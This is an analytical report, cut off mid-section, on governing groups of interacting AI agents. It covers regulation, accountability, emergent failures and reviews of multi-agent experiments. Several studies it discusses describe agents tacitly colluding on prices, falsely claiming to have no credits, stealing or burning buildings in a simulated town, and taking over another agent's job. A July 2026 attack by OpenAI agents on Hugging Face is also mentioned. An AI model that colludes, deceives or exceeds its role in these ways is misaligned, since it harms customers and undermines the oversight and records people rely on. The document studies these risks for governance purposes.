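# Governing groups of AI agents whose collective behaviour cannot be measured: regulation, accountability and emergent failures

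## AI agents, groups of agents and what governing them requires

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Today's agents are usually built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some consumers use them to shop. As agents multiply, they begin to act on one another's outputs, either because someone connected them or because they happen to work in the same place. Research on agent safety has mostly dealt with single agents, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources observed in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The governance of groups of agents is a newer subject, and it is not settled whether the tools for governing single agents also work for groups.

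### Agents and multi-agent systems

The department's text summarises *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a longer report that the department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The report defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the tools available to it and observes what happened. For example, an agent asked to find a hotel near a conference looks up the venue, searches for rooms close by and, if the first choice is full, tries the next. The definition excludes a chatbot that answers once and stops, and a fixed script that calls a language model at one of its steps.

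An AI agent has three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. The scaffold is software that gives the model access to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a company database. Agents built on the same model can therefore have very different powers, with one able only to read documents and another able to spend money. The harness may also stop the agent at certain points until a person approves. The agent's autonomy depends largely on how many of these stops there are and where they come. Words like "plan" here describe a pattern in the model's outputs and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

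A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. They can do so through messages, structured requests from one program to another, or a file that both read and change. The agents need not be designed as a group. Two assistants that work for different employees form a multi-agent system as soon as they edit the same calendar. The agents can also be identical. If a firm runs a hundred copies of one design at once, each copy counts as an agent because it has its own record of its inputs and actions.

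### Three settings

Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in them, rather than by architecture or task.

In the singular setting, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer might use one agent to read incoming claims and pass each claim's policy number, date and amount to a second agent, which assesses the claim. The insurer chose both agents, set their permissions, and can read their logs and switch either off.

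In the federated setting, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. A common example is an online marketplace where each retailer runs its own pricing agent, the marketplace sets the terms, and no retailer can look inside a competitor's system. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

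The open setting has no common authority. For example, a shopper's personal agent may visit the website of a store that has never agreed to deal with it, and neither side can be sure who is responsible for the other. Voluntary standards, such as registers that link agents to their owners, may provide some assurance, but most of that infrastructure was immature in 2026. The report advises organisations that deploy agents in this setting that it is safest to assume any counterparty may be hostile.

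Organisations decide which setting an agent operates in, and the same agent can be in two at once. According to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, Amazon stopped Muse, Meta's personal agent, from shopping on its site, saying that the agent violated its conditions of use, while Walmart planned to admit Muse within limits it had set. At Walmart, Muse would operate under something like federated governance. At a shop with no such agreement, it is an unknown outside agent. A firm can also change setting without noticing. If it builds a customer-service system for human customers, the system leaves the singular setting when a customer sends an agent instead, because it then contains an agent that the firm does not govern. The further a deployment moves from the singular setting, the fewer of the available controls the deploying organisation holds, and much of the Australian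 report maps who holds the others.

### How common interacting agents are

Agents were widespread by late 2026, but few firms had deliberately connected them into groups. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups around mid-2026, found that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". The main exception was coding tools, some of which start several worker agents and divide a job among them. For *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 501 business and technology leaders in the United States between April and June, and 15% said that their organisations had scaled up orchestrated use of multiple agents across functions. The share among all firms is probably lower, because the survey included only organisations that were at least piloting agents.

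Unplanned contact between agents is harder to count. In October The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) reported a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, commissioned by the software company Dataiku. Of those surveyed, 9% said that their organisations ran more than 500 agents, and only 10% thought that their organisation could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent across its environments within one to two hours. The survey did not measure links between agents, but several hundred agents that share a company's documents and calendars will almost certainly interact.

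The most recent numbers come from shopping, and they show rapid growth but a small share of purchases. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a company that sells fraud prevention to online merchants, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, which implies that the earlier level was close to zero. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but accounted for well below 1% of all purchases, according to a Turkish news report, Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. These figures are the vendors' own. An order from an agent is an interaction between agents only if the shop also uses an agent, for example to set the price or answer the query.

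### Regulation, accountability and liability

NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* describes a Visa study of 22 AI models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of test runs. In more than half of the failures, they bought something that did not match the customer's request. There are three ways to respond to a wrong purchase, and each requires different information.

Regulation sets duties in advance. A rule might require an agent to pass a test before it may spend money, or to identify itself to every shop it visits. To write and enforce such a rule, a regulator has to know what the duty applies to, such as a model, a complete agent or a firm, and be able to check whether it meets the standard before any harm occurs. Visa's failure rates are this kind of information, since anyone with the test can run it before customers lose money.

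Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an outcome afterwards and bear the consequences. It requires a record of which agent did what, in what order, and on whose authority. Reid and colleagues distinguish two ways this record can fail. It can fail to support causal attribution, which establishes which agent caused the outcome, or principal attribution, which establishes on whose behalf that agent was acting. For example, a log may show exactly which agent placed a ruinous order but not whom it was acting for, because a whole department shared the account it ran on. In another case, every agent in a chain may have a named owner, but nobody can work out which agent caused the outcome.

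Liability is the duty to pay. Under an ordinary fault rule, the person who suffered the loss must show that somebody else was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness but still requires proof of causation. Contracts can assign a loss with even less information. Digiday reports that Target's terms treat whatever an agent buys on a shopper's behalf as a purchase the shopper authorised, so the shopper bears the loss whether or not anyone learns why the agent went wrong. American Express, by contrast, protects its customers against some charges that result from agents' errors. These contracts bind only their parties, so a bystander who loses money because of two agents has no contract to rely on.

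In practice, these duties don't always occur together. A company can pay for a failure without explaining it, or fully explain a failure that broke no rule.

### The argument from unmeasurable interaction

Several lines of recent work on AI agents together raise a general doubt about whether groups of agents can be governed in the usual way. The argument for this doubt has four premises.

1. Some harms come from the interaction between agents, and nobody can find them by examining the agents singly.
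2. Nobody can yet measure or predict that interaction well enough.
3. Agents are entering systems that society relies on.
4. Regulation needs something that a regulator can test beforehand, and accountability needs a cause that somebody can trace afterwards.

Conclusion: both regulation and accountability fall short for collective failures.

The pricing agents on the marketplace illustrate the first premise. One agent raises a price by a dollar. The other, instructed only to earn its owner a good return, matches the rise instead of undercutting it, and the first agent raises the price again. The agents have exchanged no messages and neither owner asked for a cartel, yet customers pay more than they would under competition. Someone who inspected either agent alone would see a program responding sensibly to a rival's price. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026)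 argues more generally that evaluating one model in isolation cannot assess failures of miscoordination, conflict and collusion among agents.

Those who hold the second premise first cite current practice. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* criticised developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation although the systems would soon be interacting. Reid and colleagues also list several reasons why testing a whole group is hard. Its membership changes while it runs, the agents adapt to one another, and two runs from an identical starting point can end differently, so a single trial proves little. The number of situations to cover also grows combinatorially. If each of ten agents could be in just ten states, the group could be in ten billion. Testers therefore use small, simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between what they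 see and what happens in deployment. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, expected people to lose track of millions of agents producing behaviour "we never foresaw or intended".

The usual evidence for the third premise is a list of deployments. The Australian report mentions a trial by the telecommunications company Telstra in which agents detect a network outage and repair it by moving critical applications to healthy hardware. It also mentions Tesla's Autobidder, an automated system that bids on behalf of a large battery in South Australia, and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which since January 2026 has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

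The fourth premise has two parts, which rest on different grounds. In conventional risk management, an assessor lists everything a new system may do and then decides whether to approve it. No such list exists for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The second part concerns what they call diffuse causation, where harm arises from many individually reasonable actions and there is no decisive step for an investigator to find. The investigator can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a set. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes much further and claims to prove, within a formal model of humans and agents acting together, that accountability must fail once the agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold. Accountability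 became a pressing practical question in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

If tests of single agents miss the harm (premise 1) and no adequate test of the group exists (premise 2), then a regulator who needs a test has none. The argument about accountability needs one more step. Saying that one agent caused a loss usually means that the loss would not have happened without it, which is a claim about how all the other agents would have behaved in its absence. So if we cannot predict how a group will behave, we also cannot say afterwards which agent made the difference, even with complete logs. Neither inference depends on premise 3, but it explains why the problem matters, since few people would mind if agents doing trivial tasks were just as unpredictable.

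The argument depends heavily on how strictly we read three of its phrases. "Well enough" might mean well enough to certify a group of agents as safe, or only well enough to tell that one arrangement is riskier than another. The "something" that a regulator tests might be the behaviour of the whole group or the conduct of a firm, such as whether it keeps logs. A "traceable cause" might be one decisive agent, or only an organisation whose agents were involved. On the strict readings the conclusion follows easily, but premises 2 and 4 become very strong claims. On the looser readings premise 4 is easier to accept, but much less follows from it. The conclusion does not mention liability, and whether what it says about accountability also applies to liability depends on how much proof of causation a given legal rule requires.

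## Failures that arise from interaction

The argument's first premise is that examining agents one at a time misses some harms that come from their interaction. Whether this is true depends on what counts as examining an agent and which failures we mean.

### What makes a failure emergent

An emergent failure is a harmful outcome that interaction between agents produces and that examining each agent alone would not reveal. To check whether interaction produced the harm, a tester can keep every agent the same and change only what passes between them, such as which agent receives whose output or what the shared rules allow. If the harm would still occur, interaction did not produce it. To check whether examining an agent alone would reveal the failure, the tester can run it with its own instructions and tools, on any inputs, and see whether it breaks a standard that could have been stated without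 knowing what the other agents do. If it does, that agent is faulty and the failure is not emergent.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), gives a hypothetical case that meets both tests. During a city power cut, one agent monitors the grid and another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable". In engineering this means that the substation is no longer about to set off further failures, although it still cannot carry a full load. The announcement agent takes the word to mean "fixed", as a press officer would, and tells residents to resume normal use. Thousands of appliances come on at once and the substation fails again. The engineering report was accurate and the announcement was an ordinary reading of it, so the mismatch is a property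 of the pair rather than of either agent.

Some failures look similar but come from faults in individual agents. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and turns 10,500 units into 105,000. A purchasing agent orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The loss is so large because the agents are connected, but a test of the forecasting agent on bar charts would have found the original fault, and a test of the purchasing agent with an absurd forecast would have shown that it accepts one. Reid and colleagues count such cascades among the failures of multi-agent systems, which is sensible for a firm deciding what to guard against. For a regulator, they are easier to deal with than failures that arise only from interaction, because testing each agent separately works.

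Agents can also go wrong together without affecting one another. If a bank runs five fraud-detection agents adapted from the same base model, all five may miss a scheme whose wording that model misclassifies, even if they never exchange a message. This is correlated error in a monoculture, and it defeats the bank's reliance on redundancy. Five independent detectors that each missed one fraud in ten would all miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 cases, but if their errors coincided completely, the five together would still miss one in ten. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, in which agents push one another towards the same error through their messages.

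Finally, someone may have intended the coordination. If two retailers instruct their pricing agents to keep prices high together, the harm occurs through the agents' interaction, but an investigator can find its cause by reading the instructions. A case is harder to classify when nobody told the agents to cooperate but somebody set up incentives that rewarded cooperation.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

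The Cooperative AI Foundation's report, led by Lewis Hammond, sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

A failure to cooperate is called miscoordination when the agents have the same goal, as with the substation, and conflict when their goals differ. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of conflict. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each does its own task better with more of it. When the requests add up to more than 20, the server multiplies each one by the square of the ratio of capacity to total demand. If all five agents ask for 8 units, each receives 2, whereas each would have received 4 if all had asked for 4. Agents whose prompts ranked the system's needs above their own lost less to these cuts than agents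 with the opposite ranking, but they did not avoid them.

Collusion is cooperation where nobody outside the group wants it. The two pricing agents that follow each other's price rises are an example.

The same disposition can be good in one group and harmful in another. A supply chain needs agents that readily adjust to their partners, but that readiness is harmful in a competitive market. A tester therefore cannot pass or fail a single agent for cooperativeness without knowing where it will work. Making every agent faithful to its principal does not solve the problem either, because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, agents that serve their principals well can still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

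Behind these three failure modes the taxonomy places seven risk factors, which are largely independent of what the agents' goals are.

| Risk factor | How it contributes |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links greatly changes the whole group's behaviour |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices among agents, favours undesirable behaviour |
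| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises and so miss mutual gains |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new goals or capabilities |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new kinds of attack and vulnerability |

The taxonomy's factors overlap and are not meant to be exhaustive. They also cover more than emergent failure as defined here. The network effects factor, for example, includes both errors that propagate and correlated failures among similar agents. The taxonomy covers risks that become harder or change in kind when there are many agents, so we cannot tell from a failure's inclusion whether tests of single agents would have missed it.

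### Every part passes and the whole fails

Besides examples, Premise 1 needs a reason why a system can fail when all its parts pass. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, gives a formal one. It proves that some systems break a rule as a whole even though every component passes its own check on every decision.

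The proof is short. Two groups of loan applicants have the same distribution of true creditworthiness, but the members of one group have thin credit files, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain. Each component gives an applicant a cautious score:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty + noise

Here λ is a positive number that sets how heavily the component penalises uncertainty. The component approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Its local check requires that two applicants with the same score and decision context get the same decision. The component always passes this check because it applies one threshold to everybody. The collective rule requires the two groups' approval rates to differ by less than a set amount.

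Suppose there is no noise, λ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, and the uncertainty is 0.30 for applicants with full files and 0.65 for those with thin ones. If two applicants both have an estimate of 0.65, the one with a full file scores 0.56 and gets the loan, while the one with a thin file scores 0.455 and does not. The local check never compares these two people because their scores differ. Over many applicants, the thin-file group receives fewer approvals, and if the gap is wide enough, the system breaks the collective rule without any local violation.

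De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also simulated 200 such components, which adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about losses, without coordinating. The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05, the maximum permitted, to 0.41, but no component failed its check. The components were fixed formulas, not language models. The researchers drew each adjustment from a distribution with a positive average, so the widening gap was largely built into the simulation.

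The proof shows that a group of agents can fail a collective rule even when every agent passes its own checks. It does not show that such failures are common, and it would still hold if 99 groups in 100 complied with the rule. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state this limit explicitly, and they describe the thin-file simulation as mainly a matter of shared signals and uneven measurement rather than a general proof of emergence.

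The proof also works with a single component. On its own, that component approves fewer thin-file applicants, and anyone who compared its approval rates across groups of applicants would notice. The check was too weak, and by the definition above this is not an emergent failure. The paper lists six ways in which a system can fail to comply even though each of its parts does, and others on the list do require several agents. For example, suppose one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to send email outside the firm. Each permission is valid, but if the first agent can pass text to the second, together they can send the records out.

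### Is "emergent" only a name for what nobody checked?

Given the weakness in the proof, one could object more generally that perhaps every supposedly emergent failure would have shown up in some test of a single agent, and that people call it emergent only because nobody ran that test.

The following example and its numbers are invented. Each lender is checked by comparing its approval rates across groups, a check strong enough to expose the thin-file case. Lender A approves 80% of its applicants from each of two groups, and lender B approves 20% from each, so both pass. A routing agent sends lender A 80 of every 100 applicants from group 1 but only 20 of every 100 from group 2, and sends the rest to lender B. Overall, 68% of group 1 is approved (64 applicants by A and 4 by B), compared with 32% of group 2 (16 by each lender). This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference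 that is absent from every subset of the data appears in the total.

The obvious reply is that the router is at fault, since anyone who counted its referrals would see 80 against 20. But unequal referral is not the same thing as unequal approval. The gap in approvals is the product of two differences:

gap = (share of group 1 sent to A − share of group 2 sent to A) × (A's approval rate − B's approval rate)

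With the numbers above, this is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percentage points. If both lenders approved half of their applicants, the same router would cause no gap. Suppose lender A used to approve 20% of applicants, like B, and then relaxed its standards for everyone. That change would open a gap of 36 points, even though lender A treated both groups the same and the router had not changed. There might also be a respectable reason for the router's pattern, such as sending people to the bank where they already hold an account.

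The router is faulty only if it has a duty to refer the two groups in equal proportions. If a law or contract imposes that duty, testing the router alone will reveal the breach, and the failure is not emergent. Otherwise, every agent meets every standard that applies to it, and the harm arises only when the agents are combined. An investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always write a rule for one component that would have prevented it. Adding such a rule is often the best way to repair the system, but it does not show that the component was faulty beforehand.

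The objection therefore holds in many cases, but not in general. No test of lender A, however thorough, shows where the router sends people. Someone who knew how all three agents respond to every input, and how they are connected, could work out the result, but they would be examining the group.

Anyone who has the referral shares and the approval rates can easily predict the gap, and it is even easier to detect by counting approvals. If one firm runs all three agents and never counts approvals, it has neglected a simple check of the whole system and shouldn't be able to use emergence as an excuse. In a federated setting, the same numbers may be split among three companies, none of which can calculate the gap alone. In either setting, a failure can be both emergent and predictable, so premise 1 doesn't support premise 2, the claim that nobody can measure or predict interaction well enough.

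### Experiments with language-model agents

The cases above are hypothetical or use simple formulas. Huang and colleagues instead tested language-model agents in 15 scenarios, running most of them only a few times under each condition. They conclude that collusion, conformity and similar behaviours "arise frequently across repeated trials", but their counts support a more cautious conclusion.

In the pricing scenario, three seller agents offered an identical product that cost each of them 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, every seller posted a price and sent the others a short message, and the lowest price won the sale. The prompts did not mention coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices trended upwards or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic prompts, in none of five when the prompts added advice to value long-term returns, and in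 three of five when they also gave the agents a patient, reward-seeking persona.

There are too few runs to attribute the collusion to the persona. If three of the last ten runs were going to end in collusion whatever the prompt, all three would fall under the same prompt one time in six. The measure of collusion is also loose, because a price that rises over ten rounds does not show that the sellers meet the paper's formal definition of tacit collusion. That definition requires that the other sellers' responses prevent a seller who undercuts them from gaining in the long run.

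One conformity scenario used a false news story. Seven agents searched popular outlets, three checked specialist sources, and a summary agent gave the final verdict, which was wrong in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the summary agent followed a mistaken majority. However, in four of those six runs, more agents had judged the story false than true, so the summary agent overruled a group that was mostly right. It may have given too much weight to the fame and popularity of the sources, and a tester could check this by examining the summary agent alone.

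A second conformity scenario provides better evidence. Ten agents debated whether to fix a faulty phone by slowing down its processor or by patching its software, and the researchers had set the patch as the correct answer. The group contained either seven analysts who relied on customer reviews and three engineers, or the reverse. A moderator whose prompt initially favoured the patch chose it in all four runs with an engineer majority, but chose the wrong remedy in all four runs with an analyst majority. Only the makeup of the group differed between the two sets of runs. A tester could probably reproduce the error by giving the moderator alone a script in which seven participants argue for the wrong remedy, but would need to know about the group to write that script.

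The same sensitivity helped when the majority was right. A moderator whose prompt favoured the wrong remedy switched to the patch in three of the four runs where engineers were the majority. Interaction also helped in a scenario where three agents with clashing cultural norms had to plan a festival. One of three runs reached the researchers' threshold for agreement when a fourth agent only summarised the others' positions, and all three did when it also proposed compromises, although that same agent also scored the agreement.

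In other scenarios, the prompts almost entirely determined the result. In one, five agents working in sequence drew up a medical treatment plan. One agent recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines support, and the next, which was instructed to act as a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a worse one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the researchers told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, while also warning them that authorities can be wrong, the final plan was incorrect in all ten runs. Because the researchers planted both the bias and the cue, this is evidence that a line of text can greatly change the output of a chain of agents, but not that agents defer to authority unprompted.

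When OpenAI's model GPT-4o received ambiguous requests directly, it asked the user what was meant. In travel and trading systems built on the same model, no agent that could have noticed the ambiguity asked in any run. One system chose one of several cities called Springfield without asking which the user meant. This comparison does not establish that interaction between agents caused the failure, because the agents also had assigned roles and the bare model did not. The first agent in each system read the user's request itself and still did not ask, so testing that agent alone, with its role instructions, might well have exposed the fault. The result does show that testing a model is not enough to establish how an agent built on it will behave.

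Results also varied between models. In a simulated warehouse, an agent that packed goods lost points whenever it stood idle. It took over another agent's job in nine of ten runs with Google's gemini-2.5-flash, but never with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In another scenario, the risk under study did not appear in any of ten runs. Since companies often replace their models, the frequency of a failure in one model does not reliably predict its frequency in the next.

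In another scenario, the researchers kept the agents the same and changed a rule. Three agents queued for one computer. Each had to complete a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, and only the first 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, and both finished while the second did not. When it cost $80, their alliance was temporary and only the first agent finished.

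Huang and colleagues classify the alliance as monopolisation. But if no agent had promoted another, the three first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded its second stage at the higher price that followed. The alliance shut out one agent but completed two jobs, where the ordinary queue would have completed none. Whether it was a failure depends on whether the group is meant to share access fairly or to finish as many jobs as possible, and somebody has to decide that before anyone can test for such a failure.

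## Measuring and predicting how groups of agents behave

The argument's second premise, that nobody can yet measure or predict the interaction between agents well enough, combines two tasks. Measuring a group means describing what it does, for example by counting the loans a set of lenders approves. Predicting means saying what the group will do later, or would do under conditions nobody has observed. A regulator could record every price on a marketplace and still not know what would happen if another seller joined.

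Two groups can also score similarly on a measure and later behave differently. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) reports simulations in which groups of language-model agents reached similar levels of cooperation through different mixtures of shared expectations, adaptation and social selection, then responded differently to disruption.

Approving a group of agents in advance requires predicting how it will behave. An inquiry after a failure relies more on measurement, but it also needs prediction to single out one agent.

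### Four meanings of "unmeasurable"

The claim that collective behaviour is unmeasurable can mean that there is no agreed quantity to measure, that nobody has access to all the data, that test results do not carry over to deployment, or that there is no ground truth to check measurements against. Some of these problems are technical and others are institutional, so they need different remedies.

The lack of an agreed quantity is partly technical. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, complain that builders of multi-agent systems work by trial and error and have no common metric. They call for a science of collective AI, and propose to base it on a metric called the collaboration gain:

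Γ = performance of the group ÷ best performance of a single agent with the same total budget

The budget might be the amount of text the agents generate or the number of times they use a tool. If five agents solve 60% of a set of problems, and one agent with the same total budget solves 50%, then Γ is 1.2. Matching the budgets is useful because five agents may otherwise do better than one simply by using five times as much computing power. However, Γ depends on how we define performance. If performance means profit, three pricing agents that keep prices high together may have a high Γ while their customers are worse off. Researchers can build better metrics, but someone with the authority to do so has to decide whose interests those metrics should reflect.

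Lack of access is an institutional problem, as when the router and the two lenders in the earlier example belong to three companies. A law can require companies to give access, as some governments already require petrol stations to report their prices. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that the collective dynamics of language-model agents can be observed directly because the agents interact in natural language. This helps only those who can read the messages, and it doesn't help with pricing agents that coordinate without messages or with agents that write false records.

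Test results fail to carry over to deployed groups mainly for technical reasons. A test group may differ from the deployed group in its size, members, or who interacts with whom, and any of these differences can change the outcome. Tests on live agent networks reduce these differences, but they need the consent of whoever runs the network.

The lack of ground truth can be an institutional problem or a technical one. Suppose a program labels an agent's claim to have no money as deceptive. An accurate ledger will show whether the agent lied. If nobody kept a ledger, the problem is institutional, and better record-keeping would solve it for future cases. But no ledger could contain the prices that sellers would have charged if their agents had never interacted. Anyone who needs those prices has to estimate them with a model of the market, and whether the model is right is a technical question.

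### Measuring coordination

We might want to measure whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests this by looking for synergy, which is information that several sources provide jointly but that none provides alone. For example, many staircases have one light with a switch at each end. You can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but you can if you know both. Information theory measures in bits how much one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. If every combination of positions is equally likely, each switch alone gives 0 bits about the light and the two together give 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

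Riedl's agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each agent named a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and were not told how many others there were. After each round, the only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent reacts the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target, so the agents need to react differently from one another.

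One of Riedl's tests compares how well the whole group and its individual members predict the group's next result:

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the difference between the group's total and the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. I(A ; B) is the number of bits of information that A gives about B. The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error. The second adds up how well each agent's guess predicts that next error on its own. If S is positive, the group's current error carries information about its next error that the agents' separate guesses do not account for.

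Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The synergy score was significant at the 5% level in about 3.5% of the groups, which is no more than we would expect by chance. But when he pooled all the groups' results, the evidence for synergy was very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The pooled result is good evidence that such groups can have synergy, but it's of little use to a regulator who has to assess a single group.

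The score is also hard to interpret as a sign of danger. If ten identical agents always act alike, and any one of them fully reveals the group's next state, which contains 1 bit of information, then the first term is 1 and the sum is 10, so S is −9. A monoculture could therefore score very low even though all its agents would fail together. Riedl acknowledges that redundancy can make the score negative even when synergy exists. His other main test separates synergy from redundancy, but he calculated it only for pairs of agents, so it can miss patterns among three or more.

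A high score isn't necessarily good or bad either, because neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group would find the target. Groups with more of both did better. Riedl also tested three prompts and found that they changed how the agents coordinated. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only under the prompt that gave agents personas and told them to think about what others might do. The overall success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts, so a regulator who checked only results would have missed this change. These findings come from a single game, and Riedl says that establishing synergy across tasks will need more work.

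### Measuring harm

Regulators usually care more about how good or bad a group's outcomes are than about its structure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures these outcomes in social dilemmas, where each participant gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do.

They asked three models to write strategies for three games, under instructions to favour either the agent's own interests or the group's. Each model first described its strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. The programs could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the model, and a developer could read them before deployment. Willis and colleagues scored each group by its welfare efficiency:

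welfare efficiency = (total reward − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

In the public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that recovers only if they leave enough of it.

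Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. The table shows the averages after 2,000 rounds of imitation.

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users whose agents favour the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% |
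| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 56% |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 19% |

Part of this decline comes from the games rather than the models. In the public goods game, a player who pays in 1 gets back 2 divided by the number of players. This return is 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64, so a player in the larger group gains almost twice as much by keeping the money. Human players who copied whoever earned most would face the same incentives. To isolate the effect of group size, an experiment would have to hold this return constant.

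In the common pool game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite achieved good welfare in groups of four whatever the mixture of instructions. In groups of 64, it reached only about 50% even when every strategy was supposed to favour the group, while the other two models still did well. A developer who tested only groups of four would have missed this weakness.

A regulator could not use these results to give each model a single grade. Gemini was the most robust model in the public goods game, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most robust in the collective risk game. The measure also ignores how earnings are distributed. In the collective risk game, a group gets the top score when exactly half of its members contribute in every round, although each contributor earns 2 per round and each free-rider earns 3. Willis and colleagues describe the results as indications of risk rather than precise predictions. Real agents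 may negotiate, revise their strategies or choose between more than two actions, and their users don't always switch to whatever earns the most.

An alternative is to give agents a much richer environment and measure many things at once. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town built by their company, Emergence AI. Its agents can talk, vote, trade credits, steal, hit one another and set fire to buildings, and they die if they run out of energy. The researchers ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

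They tracked eleven indicators, including survival, crimes, votes, inequality and deception, and the ranking of the towns depended on the indicator. All ten agents survived in both the Claude and Gemini towns, but the Claude agents committed no crimes, while crimes in the Gemini town rose steadily throughout. But the Claude town had the most confirmed cases of deception, with 18, mainly agents that begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed they had some. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they all died.

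Some indicators include a judgement about what a good society looks like. Akkil and colleagues treat a town as healthy if between 55% and 85% of votes on proposals are in favour, and describe anything higher as rubber-stamping. In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour. This might reflect thoughtless conformity or a series of sensible proposals, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

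The deception indicator shows how hard it is to measure behaviour without ground truth. A language model flagged 81 statements across the five towns as deceptive. When Akkil and colleagues checked them against the credit ledger and other logs, they confirmed 39 and set aside 11 that belonged to experiments the agents had declared. Another 14 were not deceptive, and some of these were truthful reports of thefts or fires. The remaining 17 were claims within the agents' own stories, which no record could confirm or refute. The simulation logged every action, but a regulator examining agents from several firms would usually have much less to check against.

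The mixed town provides some evidence that test results do not carry over from one group to another. Violations made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved agents around them restrained them. However, every agent in the Grok town died within four days, so the two rates may cover very different lengths of time. Crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, so a longer period would lower the average rate even without any restraint. The evidence that Claude agents behaved worse in the mixed town is even weaker, consisting of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

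Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but their detailed figures come from one run per town. They do not claim to rank the models. They noticed the towns had diverged within the first week, and suggest that early data might predict later outcomes. Such forecasts would be very useful to a regulator, but they didn't test any.

### How group size changes the outcome

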